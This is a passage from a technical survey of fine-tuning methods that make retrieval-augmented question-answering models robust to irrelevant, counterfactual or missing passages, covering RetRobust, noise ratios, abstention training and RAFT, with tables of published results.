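| KAFT targets; "relevant" means the passage contains the answer string | 35% | 20% | 51% |
| KAFT targets; stricter test of relevance | 5% | 33% | 54% |
| As above, without TriviaQA | 0% | 52% | 69% |

The stricter test also required the passage to share words with the question and to pass a check by a model that predicts whether one text entails another.

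An idealised model shows why unsupported answers might have this effect. Suppose a model copies its answer from the passage with probability *w* and otherwise answers from memory, which gives the target with probability *m*. In a share *n* of the training examples, the passage does not contain the target, and the model can't tell these examples from the rest. The average loss is

$$L(w) = -(1-n)\log\big(w + (1-w)m\big) - n\log\big((1-w)m\big)$$

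and it is lowest at

$$w^* = 1 - \frac{n}{1-m}$$

or at zero if this is negative. If memory is right half the time, the best copying rate is 90% when 5% of the answers are unsupported, but only 30% when 35% are. It reaches zero at 50%. Copying always fails on an unsupported example, while memory sometimes works, so each such example pushes the model towards memory. If it cannot recognise these examples, it also copies less from good passages.

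The formula also implies that a model with a better memory should stop copying sooner. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that larger models tended to ignore passages more, especially after ordinary fine-tuning.

Replacing the true answer with the closed-book answer does not change *w*\* in this idealised model, because the model can still get the target answer only from memory. Being able to tell which passages are irrelevant helps more. KAFT's labels encourage this, and stricter filtering removes the hardest cases, in which a passage contains the answer string but does not support it.

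The steady rise in the published scores cannot be clearly attributed to fewer unsupported answers, because the steps also change other things. The first step changes the target for irrelevant passages, and the last removes an entire dataset. PaLM's largest gain, from 33% to 52%, came in that last step, when the estimated share of unsupported answers fell by only five percentage points. The middle step comes closest to isolating the effect, because it changes only the test of relevance. It raised controllability by 13 points on PaLM and 3 on T5. Controllability rose as unsupported answers fell, but these results do not establish how much a given amount of noise reduces it.

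### Separate answers from the passage and from memory

A model can avoid choosing between the passage and its memory by giving both answers. In *DisentQA*, Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) trained T5 to write a "contextual" answer from the passage followed by a "parametric" answer from memory.

One of their questions asks which country borders both Belarus and Romania. With the original passage, the contextual and parametric targets are both "Ukraine". With a passage edited to name Brazil, the contextual target is "Brazil". With a random passage or none, the contextual target is "unanswerable". The parametric target is "Ukraine" in every case.

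They also trained models that give only the contextual answer, to find out which examples mattered. The table shows the 11-billion-parameter version's accuracy on 1,365 Natural Questions items, where the correct response to a random passage is "unanswerable".

| Training passages | Original passage | Counterfactual passage | Random passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 79.3% | 66.8% | Not trained to abstain |
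| Original and counterfactual | 80.7% | 79.6% | Not trained to abstain |
| Original, random and empty | 80.8% | 69.3% | 27.7% |
| All four | 78.3% | 85.0% | 99.3% |

Without counterfactual examples, the model recognised only 27.7% of random passages as unhelpful, even though it had trained on such passages. One likely reason is that an original passage and the model's memory often give the same answer, so the model can do well in training without learning to tell the two apart. In a counterfactual example the two answers differ, so the model has to read the passage to get the answer it is trained to give.

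The two-answer version gave similar contextual answers and usually distinguished between the two sources. With counterfactual passages, its two answers were identical 18.5% of the time, compared with 92.5% for a version trained without random and empty passages.

The parametric answer depended partly on the passage. It was correct 31.1% of the time with no passage and 44.7% with a counterfactual one. Neeman and colleagues suggest that the model learned to use hints in the edited text. For example, if a passage says Brazil borders Poland, Slovakia and Hungary, the list of neighbors still points to Ukraine.

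The model may also have learned some of its "memory" answers during fine-tuning. Parametric accuracy with no passage fell to 7.4% on questions whose answers did not appear among the training answers. The parametric target is always the true answer, whether or not the original model knew it, which encourages this kind of learning.

Neeman and colleagues tested only with gold passages, edited gold passages, and random or empty passages, and they note that on-topic distractors would be harder. Giving both answers is useful when a person can investigate the disagreement, but an automated system still has to choose one.

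### Following or resisting false passages

*Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) trains models to follow the passage. Ju, Wang and Zhang released 99,094 examples based on SQuAD and TriviaQA, each with the original answer replaced by another of the same type, and the model is trained to give the replacement. If a passage says that the Virgin Mary appeared to Kiyomori at Lourdes, the model should answer "Kiyomori", not "Saint Bernadette Soubirous".

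One argument for training a model to give the answer in a counterfactual passage is that the model can get it right only by reading the passage, because its memory holds a different answer. Developers may want a model to follow the passage because it may contain newer information than the model, or private information that the model never saw in training, such as a company's current leave policy. An answer taken from a passage is also easier for a user to check.

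Ju and colleagues did not train a model on the dataset, so its effect is unknown. Their quality check covered 200 SQuAD examples and tested only simple properties, such as whether the replacement appeared in the passage, so it could not catch implausible claims such as the actor David Soul being born in "Amritsar, Illinois". In another published example, the target answer is "Sri Lanka", but the excerpt from the edited passage still says the Maldives. Unless this is a misprint, the example would train a model to give an answer that the passage does not support, which is the problem Li and colleagues found in TriviaQA.

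The dataset also contains no distractors, so training on it alone would give a model no practice in ignoring unhelpful passages. When Li and colleagues trained only on relevant passages, robustness fell further than with any other method they tried. Their training set had no counterfactual passages, but adding them would not have taught the model when to stop copying from passages.

RAAT, a method from Fang and colleagues, rewards the true answer when a false passage is present. The case for resisting false passages is that search results contain errors and jokes that a model may already have learned enough to reject. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham Van and Tran (2026) give the example of a search engine's answers in May 2024, which recommended putting glue in pizza sauce and eating one rock a day. Both answers were faithful to the retrieved pages, a forum joke and a satirical article respectively.

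Pham Van and Tran argue that neither policy can be best everywhere. They give a system +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Let π be the share of answers given by retrieved texts that are right. If a method does not adjust to π, its average score is

$$S(\pi) = \pi\,S(1) + (1-\pi)\,S(0)$$

where S(1) is its score when the retrieved text is right and S(0) is its score when the text is wrong. This is a straight line, so a method with a high S(1) and a very low S(0) does well only where most retrieved texts are right.

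The test used questions paired with small sets of facts from Wikidata, some of which had been made false. With a Qwen model, methods that followed the supplied facts scored between 64 and 72 (out of a maximum of 100) when the facts were right, and between −57 and −74 when they were wrong. Astute RAG, which starts from the model's own knowledge, scored 40 and −8. If the two scores are weighted by how often the facts are right and wrong, a method scoring 70 and −60 would beat Astute RAG only if more than about 63% of questions came with correct facts.

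A fixed training target has the same limitation. Always rewarding the passage's answer suits a well-maintained company database, but for an unreliable collection of web pages on familiar subjects, it is better to reward the answer from the model's memory. Pham Van and Tran let the user state how often the retrieved text is likely to be right (π), and their system combines this with estimates of how reliable the model's own knowledge is. When they set π correctly, the system scored higher than the best existing method at every mixture of right and wrong facts. The advantage disappeared when the model lacked the relevant knowledge. Their facts came from a database, so results may differ for ordinary passages, and a developer may not know π.

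*Parameters vs. Context* (2026) tries to fine-tune models to choose between the passage and their own memory when the two conflict. Its method, TRACE, has several AI agents debate a conflict and turns the debate into training examples that favor the answer from the more reliable source. The work covers only questions for which the passage or the model's memory can support the right answer. When neither can, it may be better to train the model to say it doesn't know.

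### "Unknown" as the target

Training a model to say "I don't know" should reduce false answers, but it can also make the model refuse questions it could have answered. The developer has to decide whether the model should refuse whenever the passage is bad, or only when it also can't answer from memory.

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a model to refuse based mainly on the passage. They call a context sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible, definite answer. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open model, on 2,000 examples from each of two datasets whose questions often require combining several facts. In one version, they changed the target answer to "I don't know" for 400 examples with insufficient context, and in another they did so for 400 examples chosen at random.

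| Training | MuSiQue: correct | MuSiQue: abstained | HotpotQA: correct | HotpotQA: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 11.8% | 46.6% | 9.2% |
| True answers only | 31.4% | 0% | 43.4% | 0% |
| 20% "I don't know", at random | 23.0% | 1.2% | 41.6% | 0.8% |
| 20% "I don't know", insufficient context | 23.0% | 2.2% | 41.2% | 2.0% |

The fine-tuned models abstained less often than the original, even though a fifth of their training targets were refusals. They also gave fewer correct answers. This is weak evidence against refusal training in general, because Joren and colleagues describe the training as unstable and kept the version of each model that gave the most correct answers. This choice may have favoured versions that rarely abstained.

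Refusing whenever the context is insufficient would also discard many correct answers. Joren and colleagues found that leading models of 2024 answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time when the context was insufficient. Some of these correct answers probably came from memory, and others from partial information or lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) took the model's knowledge into account in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* They tested Qwen2.5-7B on simple factual questions with ten passages per question. When all ten passages were irrelevant, the model refused 35.5% of the questions it should have been able to answer, even before fine-tuning, which the researchers call over-refusal.

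They then compared four kinds of training. The first, an existing method called R-tuning, uses no passages and sets "I don't know" as the target for questions the model cannot answer. The second uses the same rule but adds irrelevant passages. The third mixes helpful and irrelevant passages and always sets the true answer as the target. The fourth combines the examples from the second and third. The final column below is calculated from the published precision and refusal rates.

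| Training | All irrelevant: correct or rightly refused | All irrelevant: over-refusal | One helpful passage: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0% | 35.5% | 86.3% |
| Refusals, no passages (R-tuning) | 45.7% | 67.8% | 79.3% |
| Refusals, irrelevant passages only | 62.0% | 27.0% | 64.3% |
| True answers, mixed passages | 43.0% | 0% | 82.0% |
| Combined examples | 46.0% | 2.0% | 82.7% |

R-tuning raised the overall score when every passage was irrelevant, but it nearly doubled over-refusal. Training with irrelevant passages gave the best result in that setting and reduced over-refusal. But when one of the ten passages was helpful, the model trained this way answered 64.3% of questions correctly, down from 86.3% before training. Zhou and colleagues explain that such models refuse questions they can't answer from memory and overlook the useful passage.

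The model seems to have learned to ignore passages in general, which is unsurprising because it saw no helpful passages during this fine-tuning and could do well by treating every passage as useless. Adding helpful passages largely fixed the problem, but the model trained on the combined data then refused only 6% of questions when all the passages were irrelevant. None of these mixtures both preserved the original model's use of good passages and taught it to refuse reliably.

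In *Divide-Then-Align*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025) choose the target response based on both the passages and what the model already knows. They sample several closed-book answers to test whether the model knows a fact, and use GPT-4o to judge whether the passages support the answer. The preferred response is the true answer if the model knows it or the passages support it, and "I don't know" otherwise.

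They then train on pairs of responses with direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of a preferred response relative to a rejected one. For a preferred response y_c and a rejected response y_r, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\tau\,[\,r_\theta(y_c) - r_\theta(y_r)\,]\big)$$

where r_θ is the log-probability the model gives a response, τ sets how strongly the difference counts and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. Pairs allow more specific lessons than a single target. If the model knows who plays Jason but sees only a distractor, "Steve Burton" is preferred both to the wrong name the distractor prompts and to an unnecessary refusal.

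When neither the model's memory nor the retrieved passages contain the answer, Sun and colleagues treat even the true answer as a rejected response, because they do not want to reward unsupported guesses. Ordinary fine-tuning, by contrast, always rewards the true answer. Models trained with RAAT or with RetRobust, Yoran and colleagues' method, never abstained on the test questions, although for Llama-2-7B about a third of the Natural Questions items could not be answered from either memory or the retrieved passages.

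The new method achieved 64% to 66% overall accuracy on three Llama models, higher than the alternatives tested. This measure counts a proper refusal as correct, so it is not comparable with exact match, which counts every refusal as wrong. Some training methods, such as Chain-of-Note, also have the model explain why a passage is unhelpful before it answers "unknown".

How often a model should refuse depends on how bad a wrong answer is. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *k* points. Answering is worthwhile only if the probability of being right is above *k* / (1 + *k*), which is 50% when *k* is 1 and 80% when *k* is 4. Under exact match, *k* is zero, so guessing never lowers a model's score, and a comparison based on exact match alone will favour training that never rewards a refusal.

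## Mixing relevant and irrelevant passages: RetRobust and the noise ratio

RetRobust, the method of Yoran and colleagues, uses the simplest target by always training the model to give the true answer. Only the passages vary. Some training examples have a good search result, some a poor one, and some a passage about another subject. Shen and colleagues later varied the noise ratio, which here means the share of training examples that include a distractor.

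### How RetRobust builds its examples

For a question *q* that needs only one fact, a program fetches one passage *r* and puts it in front of the question. It chooses the passage at random from three options:

$$r = \begin{cases} R_1(q) & \text{with probability } 1/3 \\ R_{\text{low}}(q) & \text{with probability } 1/3 \\ R_1(q') & \text{with probability } 1/3 \end{cases}$$

R₁(q) is the top Google result for the question, and R_low(q) is the lowest-ranked result, which is ninth on average. R₁(q′) is the top result for a different question *q*′ from the same dataset. For the question about Jason, these might be the news item about Burton's contract, the Gerhardt biography and the paragraph about Napoléon's horse. The target is "Steve Burton" in each case.

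The true noise ratio is unknown because nobody checks whether these passages contain the answer. A top result may lack it, and a low-ranked one may have it.

Yoran and colleagues trained Llama-2-13B on 1,000 examples from Natural Questions, using the ordinary likelihood loss. Li and colleagues had used more than 200,000 examples for knowledge-aware fine-tuning. No RetRobust model took longer than three and a half hours to train on a single graphics processor, partly because of low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA leaves each large weight matrix *W* as it is and learns a small correction to it:

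$$W' = W + BA$$

*B* has only a few columns and *A* only a few rows. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096 and the correction has rank 8, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. Yoran and colleagues used QLoRA, a version of LoRA that also compresses the frozen weights to save memory.

### Dropping questions that GPT-3 could not answer

Before training, Yoran and colleagues tested code-davinci-002, a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, on each question and dropped those it got wrong. They wanted to avoid teaching the model they were training to make things up, which can happen when the target answer is in neither the passage nor that model's memory.

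This filter is rough because it tests GPT-3's knowledge, while the model being trained is the smaller Llama-2-13B. Before fine-tuning, Llama-2-13B answered only 29.6% of Natural Questions test items correctly without a passage, so it probably lacked some of the answers that passed the filter. Yoran and colleagues acknowledge they can't guarantee that the answer is in the passage or in the trained model's memory.

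The filter may also make it easier for a model to do well while ignoring the passages. It favours questions about well-known facts, which a model can often answer from memory, and removes many questions about obscure facts, where a good passage may be the model's only way to reach the answer.

### Questions with several steps

2WikiMQA is a dataset of questions that require a chain of facts, such as where Isabella of Bourbon's father died. A model can split this into two intermediate questions, first who her father was (Charles I, Duke of Bourbon) and then where Charles died (Moulins). The system searches again after each intermediate question, so one bad passage can cause errors in every later step.

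To create training examples of these chains, Yoran and colleagues had code-davinci-002 write the intermediate questions and answers without any passages. They then made each step a separate training example, in which the model is given the chain so far, with its passages, and has to write the next part. They chose a top-ranked, low-ranked or random passage separately for each step. This produced 1,539 examples from 500 questions in 2WikiMQA.

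A chain can reach the right answer through wrong steps, especially if the answer is yes or no. StrategyQA, the other multi-step training set, has questions such as whether Arnold Schwarzenegger could deadlift an adult black rhinoceros, which a model has an even chance of getting right by guessing.

2WikiMQA lists the correct intermediate answers, so the researchers discarded chains that did not contain them. StrategyQA has no such list, so they checked for self-consistency by sampling five chains per question and keeping the question only if all five reached the correct final answer. Each training example used the chain the model wrote when it always chose its most probable next token. The filtering left 414 questions and 1,584 examples.

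Five chains guessing independently on a yes-or-no question would all be right only once in 32 times. Chains from the same model tend to share mistakes, so the check is weaker than this figure suggests. When the researchers read 50 chains from each dataset, they found that about 90% were correct for StrategyQA and more than 95% for 2WikiMQA.

### How irrelevant passages caused errors

Yoran and colleagues also examined how bad passages misled Llama-2-13B when it was prompted with worked examples but not fine-tuned. They read 240 cases that the model got right without a passage but wrong with a low-ranked or random one, 40 for each kind of passage on each of three datasets. In about 73% of them, the passage caused a real error. In the rest, either the new answer was acceptable or the original reasoning had also been wrong.

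On Natural Questions, the model's wrong answer appeared in the passage in 77% of cases with low-ranked passages, but in only 37% with random ones. Copying a plausible name explains most of the harm from low-ranked passages. With random passages, most wrong answers were not in the passage, so a model that only learned not to copy from them would still make many of these errors.

Low-ranked and random passages also disrupted the model's reasoning. On 2WikiMQA, 68% of the errors with low-ranked passages were in the intermediate answers, while 60% of the errors with random passages were in the intermediate questions. With random passages, the model reached no final answer within five steps on 37% of questions, usually because it was repeating itself. With top-ranked passages, this happened on 0.4% of questions.

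### What the mixture added

The comparison models included one trained without passages and one trained only on top-ranked passages. Yoran and colleagues tested each on 500 questions per dataset and averaged the scores over three training runs. Scores are exact match (EM) for Natural Questions and StrategyQA, and F1 for 2WikiMQA.

| Test set and passage | Trained and tested without passages | Trained on top-ranked only | Trained on the mixture |
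|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, top-ranked | 34.1 | 46.3 | 45.7 |
| Natural Questions, low-ranked | 34.1 | 38.2 | 37.9 |
| Natural Questions, random | 34.1 | 31.4 | 33.8 |
| 2WikiMQA, top-ranked | 42.2 | 66.7 | 66.9 |
| 2WikiMQA, low-ranked | 42.2 | 43.9 | 45.0 |
| 2WikiMQA, random | 42.2 | 37.5 | 41.6 |
| StrategyQA, top-ranked | 69.8 | 69.0 | 70.1 |
| StrategyQA, low-ranked | 69.8 | 68.1 | 68.6 |
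| StrategyQA, random | 69.8 | 66.9 | 69.9 |

Averaged over the three datasets, the mixture beat training on top-ranked passages by 0.2 points when the test passages were top-ranked, 0.4 when they were low-ranked and 3.2 when they were random. The first two differences mean little because scores often varied more than that between runs, and on Natural Questions, training on top-ranked passages was slightly better with both top-ranked and low-ranked test passages. The mixture had a clear advantage only with random passages, which are the easiest kind to recognise.

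The gain on low-ranked passages was small, possibly because the top-ranked training set already contained hard distractors, as Google's first result does not always have the answer. Adding more of them may have taught the model little.

With random passages, the RetRobust model scored within 0.6 points of the model trained and tested without passages. With low-ranked passages, it beat that model by 3.8 points on Natural Questions and 2.8 on 2WikiMQA, but was 1.2 points behind on StrategyQA. Low-ranked passages could help because some of them contained useful information. With top-ranked passages, the gains rose to 11.6 points on Natural Questions and 24.7 on 2WikiMQA. Because the RetRobust model gained from retrieved passages, it cannot have learned to ignore them all.

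These gains do not rule out the partial form of general ignoring described earlier, in which a model still overrides passages that contradict its memory. Yoran and colleagues tested no deliberately false passages, so they did not measure context reliance. (A later section examines whether tests like these can detect general ignoring.)

Much of the harm from random passages also disappeared without any training on bad passages. The table shows how many points lower Llama-2-13B scored with random passages than with no passage, averaged over the same three datasets.

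| Model | Loss from random passages |
|---|---|
| Prompted with examples that include top- and low-ranked passages | 11.7 |
| Prompted with examples that have no passages | 4.5 |
| Fine-tuned without passages | 2.7 |
| Fine-tuned on the RetRobust mixture | 0.3 |

The prompt made the biggest difference. Yoran and colleagues suggest that seeing passages in the worked examples made the model rely too much on irrelevant ones. Training on the task without passages removed more of the performance loss, and training on a mix of relevant and irrelevant passages removed nearly all of the rest. Comparing RetRobust only with the first prompted model would therefore overstate the mixture's effect.

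Yoran and colleagues also tried a method that needs no training. A separate model checks whether the passage supports the answer, and if it doesn't, the system uses the closed-book answer instead. However, this method discarded many useful passages.

A larger model could not fully replace training. With top-ranked passages on Natural Questions, RetRobust scored 45.7 and the best prompted version of the larger Llama-2-70B scored 42.4. With random passages, RetRobust scored 33.8 and Llama-2-70B scored 38.2 with the support check. The larger model knew more answers, which matters most when search fails. Yoran and colleagues also tested RetRobust on datasets it was not trained on, with mixed results that are covered in the later discussion of transfer.

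### Changing the share of distractors

RetRobust uses a single mixture, so it can't show how many bad passages a training set needs. Shen and colleagues compared training sets in which 0%, 20% or 50% of the examples had distractors in place of gold passages. The total stayed at about 3,000 examples per dataset, so the model trained on only half as many gold passages at 50% as at 0%.

They used five models, three from the Vicuna family (7, 13 and 33 billion parameters) and two from Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion). The five datasets were:

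- AmbigQA, which has general-knowledge questions
- ePQA, which has questions about products on Amazon
- MuSiQue, whose questions each need at least two passages
- SciQ, which has science questions
- TopiOCQA, in which a question such as "which club is associated with it" makes sense only after earlier turns about guinea pigs

For each distractor, the researchers retrieved ten passages and chose the one that shared the fewest words with the answer. These distractors were hard because all ten passages ranked highly for the question. The target was always the true answer, and the researchers prompted the model to use its own knowledge if the passage was unhelpful.

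The table shows recall averaged over the five models after full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights. The averages are calculated from the published scores. The last column gives recall for models trained and tested without passages.

| Dataset | Gold passage: 0% / 20% / 50% distractors in training | Distractor: 0% / 20% / 50% distractors in training | No passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | 75.6 / 76.1 / 74.8 | 15.2 / 38.2 / 41.6 | 45.6 |
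| ePQA | 80.0 / 79.1 / 79.0 | 42.2 / 49.5 / 52.7 | 53.2 |
| MuSiQue | 48.0 / 53.4 / 50.7 | 5.6 / 11.3 / 12.5 | 19.0 |
| SciQ | 81.2 / 82.4 / 81.3 | 30.5 / 53.3 / 55.0 | 59.3 |
| TopiOCQA | 68.7 / 67.8 / 67.8 | 22.8 / 35.8 / 38.0 | 45.0 |

Scores on gold passages hardly changed on four of the five datasets, even when half the training examples had distractors. Scores on distractors rose on all five. Putting distractors in 20% of the training examples was enough to produce between 70% (ePQA) and 93% (SciQ) of the total gain.

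Shen and colleagues conclude that the models can become fully robust on the easier datasets but still need to improve on MuSiQue and TopiOCQA. The averages only partly support this. On ePQA, the average is within a point of the no-passage score, but most of the questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model can score well by guessing. The averages on AmbigQA and SciQ are still about four points below the no-passage score, compared with six or seven for the two harder datasets. On MuSiQue, though, the drop caused by distractors is about a third of the no-passage score.

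The rise on distractors is large partly because fine-tuning on gold passages alone made the models worse at handling them. Before any fine-tuning, the models averaged 36.0 with distractors on AmbigQA. Training on gold passages alone lowered this to 15.2, and training with 50% distractors raised it to 41.6. The net gain over the original models was 5.6 points, compared with a difference of 26 points between the two training sets.

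The gold-passage scores are stronger evidence that the models learned to distinguish gold passages from distractors. The earlier idealised model can't make this distinction, so it copies from every passage at the same rate. If its memory is right 46% of the time, as on AmbigQA, its best copying rate falls from 100% with no distractors in training to about 63% with 20% distractors and about 8% with 50%. Its accuracy on gold passages would then fall from 100% to about 80% and 50%. The observed scores stayed almost flat, so the trained models must have treated most gold passages differently from most distractors.

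They could do this without judging whether a passage was true, because a distractor usually has no correct answer to copy. They may also have used any differences in presentation, such as length or layout, since the gold passages came from the original datasets and the distractors from a search index.

Shen and colleagues also suggest, based on results on MuSiQue, that distractors can improve the use of gold passages. Only the two Llama models improved there. The 7-billion-parameter Llama model's score rose from 32.7 to 51.4 as the share of distractors increased from 0% to 50%, while all three Vicuna models' scores fell. Each test set had only 200 questions, so differences of one or two points are weak evidence.

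LoRA gave broadly similar results to full fine-tuning. Shen and colleagues found that LoRA better preserved a model's ability to cope with distractors after training on gold passages alone. On AmbigQA, however, this advantage came from only two of the five models. One of them, Vicuna-33B, scored 53.25 both before and after training, which may mean that training barely changed its behaviour or that the results contain an error.

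### Choosing a noise ratio

The best ratio depends on how often the search system fails. If a share *d* of questions comes with only distractors, and the rest come with gold passages, a model's expected score is

$$S = (1-d)\,S_{\text{gold}} + d\,S_{\text{distractor}}$$

On AmbigQA, training with 50% distractors instead of 20% lowers the score by 1.3 points on gold passages and raises it by 3.3 on distractors, so the higher ratio is better if search fails on more than about 28% of questions. On MuSiQue, the reduction is 2.7 points and the gain only 1.1, so search would have to fail on about 70% of questions for the higher ratio to be better. The small test sets make these thresholds uncertain, but they show why a single ratio won't suit every system. For general-knowledge questions, the case for including some distractors is much stronger than the case for raising their share from 20% to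 50%.

### Several passages in one prompt

In the experiments so far, most training examples had either good or bad passages, and the model had to decide whether to use them. Most search systems supply several passages at once, and the model also has to decide which to use. The noise ratio can then refer to the share of bad passages within a prompt. (RAFT, the subject of the next section, varies the share of prompts that include the gold document as well.)

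Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Robust RAG*, trained models on prompts with three passages. They replaced gold passages one at a time with passages drawn at random from the top 20 search results for the same question. They tested the models on Natural Questions, TriviaQA, WebQuestions and HotpotQA, with the ordinary top five search results in the prompt. The table shows average EM.

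| Passages in each training prompt | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 gold | 42.0 | 45.5 |
| 2 gold, 1 random result | 42.5 | 45.8 |
| 1 gold, 2 random results | 43.0 | 46.4 |
| 3 random results | 43.8 | 47.0 |

Accuracy rose steadily as random search results replaced gold passages. Many search results for a question contain its answer, so the last row is not 100% noise, and these "random" results are very different from the off-topic passages in RetRobust.

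Training on random results may have worked better because they are more like the passages the model is given at test time. A comparison with only one passage per training prompt fits this explanation. Training on the top search result worked best for both models, followed by training on a random result for the same question. On Llama-3-8B, these scored 49.2 and 48.3, ahead of the RetRobust mixture at 47.8. Gold passages scored 46.0, and passages for other questions scored 45.9.

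Surprisingly, training only on passages for other questions worked about as well as training on gold ones. The untrained Llama-3-8B scored 34.8, so training helped even when all the passages were irrelevant. Ding and colleagues do not report closed-book scores, which would show how much of this accuracy came from the passages rather than from memory.

They also found that the choice of training passages mattered less for larger models. On Natural Questions, Qwen2.5-72B scored between 38.9 and 40.0 whether it was trained on gold passages, top results, random results or the RetRobust mixture. They concluded that powerful models may not need complex robustness training.

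This conclusion is reasonable for ordinary search results, where Yoran and colleagues also found almost no advantage from the mixture. It is less well supported for cases where search fails completely, because the mixture's advantage was with random passages, and Ding and colleagues did not test their models on those.

### Noise and position

In *OpenDecoder*, Mo, Su and colleagues (2026) used longer lists of ten passages per prompt. They kept the top five search results, added three from lower in the ranking and two from outside the top ten, and shuffled the list. They call these three groups relevant, partially relevant and irrelevant, although a high rank does not guarantee that a passage has the answer.

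OpenDecoder also tells the model how highly the search system rated each passage. As a language model writes, its attention mechanism gives each earlier token a weight, which determines how much that token influences the next one. OpenDecoder changes the calculation to

$$\text{Attn}(Q,K,V,S) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{S \cdot QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

*Q*, *K* and *V* are matrices computed from the tokens, d_k is the length of the vectors in *K*, and *S* holds the relevance scores. Tokens in the question and the highest-rated passage have a score of 1, while tokens in a passage the search system rated half as relevant get 0.5. The scores are meant to make the model pay less attention to low-rated passages, and fine-tuning teaches it to use them.

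Mo and colleagues tested several versions of the training on Qwen2.5-3B. With the passages in their original order, the model averaged an F1 of 30.1 over five datasets. Shuffling the passages raised this to 33.7, and adding the lower-ranked and off-topic passages raised it to 34.2. Most of the improvement came from shuffling. If the best passages always come first in training, a model can learn to rely on the first few without judging their content, and shuffling prevents this.

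The noise in this test was also mild. A model with ordinary fine-tuning averaged 29.7 on the original search results and 30.0 on the noisy lists, so replacing the bottom five passages did not lower its average score. This may be why noisy training helped so little. Mo and colleagues used the same 5:3:2 mixture throughout, so they did not test whether a different ratio would work better.

To vary the ratio of gold to noisy passages within a prompt, experimenters may need more gold passages than a dataset provides. *ARMOR* (2026) describes one way to get them, in which a language model writes five paraphrases of each gold document. Experimenters can then change the number of gold and noisy documents without repeating text.

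Distractors may matter more for a search agent, a model that runs its own searches over several steps. In *RAGShaper* (2026), removing distractors from an agent's training data lowered its average EM from 48.8 to 33.8. This 15-point drop is far larger than the effect of the RetRobust mixture, perhaps because an agent that follows one bad result may search for the wrong thing next. Removing the distractors also removed the examples of an agent recovering from misleading results, and the loss of those examples may explain as much of the drop as the loss of the distractors.

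## Leaving out the right document: RAFT and memorised answers

Yoran and colleagues tried to avoid training RetRobust on answers found in neither the passage nor the model's memory. Retrieval-augmented fine-tuning (RAFT; Zhang, Patil and colleagues, 2024) creates such examples on purpose. The method was designed for a fixed collection of documents, such as a company's manuals, that the developer has before training and that users will keep asking about. Memorising these documents is useful because the model can fall back on what it remembers when search fails.

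Zhang and colleagues compare the task to an open-book exam. Giving documents to an ordinary model is like sitting the exam without studying, and fine-tuning without documents is like studying without opening the book. RAFT is like practising on the exam's subject with the book open and some irrelevant pages mixed in.

### One question, with and without its documents

A RAFT example consists of a question *Q*, several documents and a reasoned answer *A*\*. A fraction *P* of the examples include the gold document *D*\* along with distractors *D*₁ to *D*ₖ, and the rest have only distractors:

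$$P:\quad Q + D^* + D_1 + \dots + D_k \rightarrow A^*$$

$$1-P:\quad Q + D_1 + \dots + D_k \rightarrow A^*$$

The target is a reasoned answer in both cases. GPT-4 wrote these answers from the question, the documents and the correct answer, quoting the documents word for word.

One HotpotQA question asks where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. Answering it requires two gold documents, one linking the family to The Oberoi Group and one placing the group's head office in Delhi. The first column below is from the RAFT paper, and the second shows the same recipe with the gold documents left out.

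| | Gold documents included | Gold documents left out |
|---|---|---|
| Documents shown | The Oberoi family, The Oberoi Group, a hotel complex in Jakarta | The hotel complex in Jakarta and other distractors |
| Quotations in the target | One from each Oberoi document | The same two |
| Final answer in the target | Delhi | Delhi |

In the first case, the model can copy the sentence "The Oberoi Group is a hotel company with its head office in Delhi." In the second, that sentence is not in the prompt, so the model can reproduce it only from memory. Zhang and colleagues intend this, writing that removing the gold documents compels the model to memorise answers instead of deriving them from the context.

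The loss on the sentence is much higher when the document is missing, which puts strong pressure on the model to memorise the sentence. Suppose each of its 13 words is one token. If the document is present and the model gives each word a probability of 0.99, the sentence adds about 0.13 to the loss before averaging. If the document is missing and each word gets 0.3, it adds about 15.7. With no document to copy from, training lowers the second figure by changing the weights until the model has memorised the sentence.

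When RAFT leaves the right document out of a training prompt, the target answer still attributes its quotations to "the document", even though no document in the prompt contains them. A model trained on such examples could learn to invent quotations when search fails on a new question, which would mislead users who rely on quotations to check answers. The RAFT paper does not report how often the model's quotations match the documents.

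### What RAFT improved

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B and tested it on HotpotQA and four other datasets. PubMedQA has yes-or-no questions about medical research. HuggingFace, Torch Hub and TensorFlow Hub test whether a model can write a correct call to a software library from its documentation.

| Model | PubMedQA | HotpotQA | HuggingFace | Torch Hub | TensorFlow Hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
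| Llama-2-7B, with documents | 58.8 | 0.03 | 26.43 | 8.60 | 43.06 |
| Fine-tuned without documents, tested without | 59.7 | 6.38 | 61.06 | 84.94 | 86.56 |
| Fine-tuned without documents, tested with | 71.6 | 4.41 | 42.59 | 82.80 | 60.29 |
| RAFT, short answers | 68.30 | 25.62 | 59.07 | **86.56** | 83.21 |
| RAFT, reasoned answers | **73.30** | 35.28 | **74.00** | 84.95 | **86.86** |
| GPT-3.5, with documents | 71.60 | **41.5** | 29.08 | 60.21 | 65.59 |

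With documents at test time, RAFT beat the model fine-tuned without documents on all five datasets. The lead was about 31 points on HotpotQA and HuggingFace, but only about 2 on PubMedQA and Torch Hub.

However, showing documents to that comparison model lowered its score on every dataset except PubMedQA. On TensorFlow Hub, the score fell from 86.56 to 60.29. A developer could have left the documents out, and RAFT's lead over the model's better score, with or without documents, is 0.3 points on TensorFlow Hub and 0.01 on Torch Hub. *ChipLingo* (2026), on training models for chip design, also reports that domain training can notably weaken a model's use of retrieved text.

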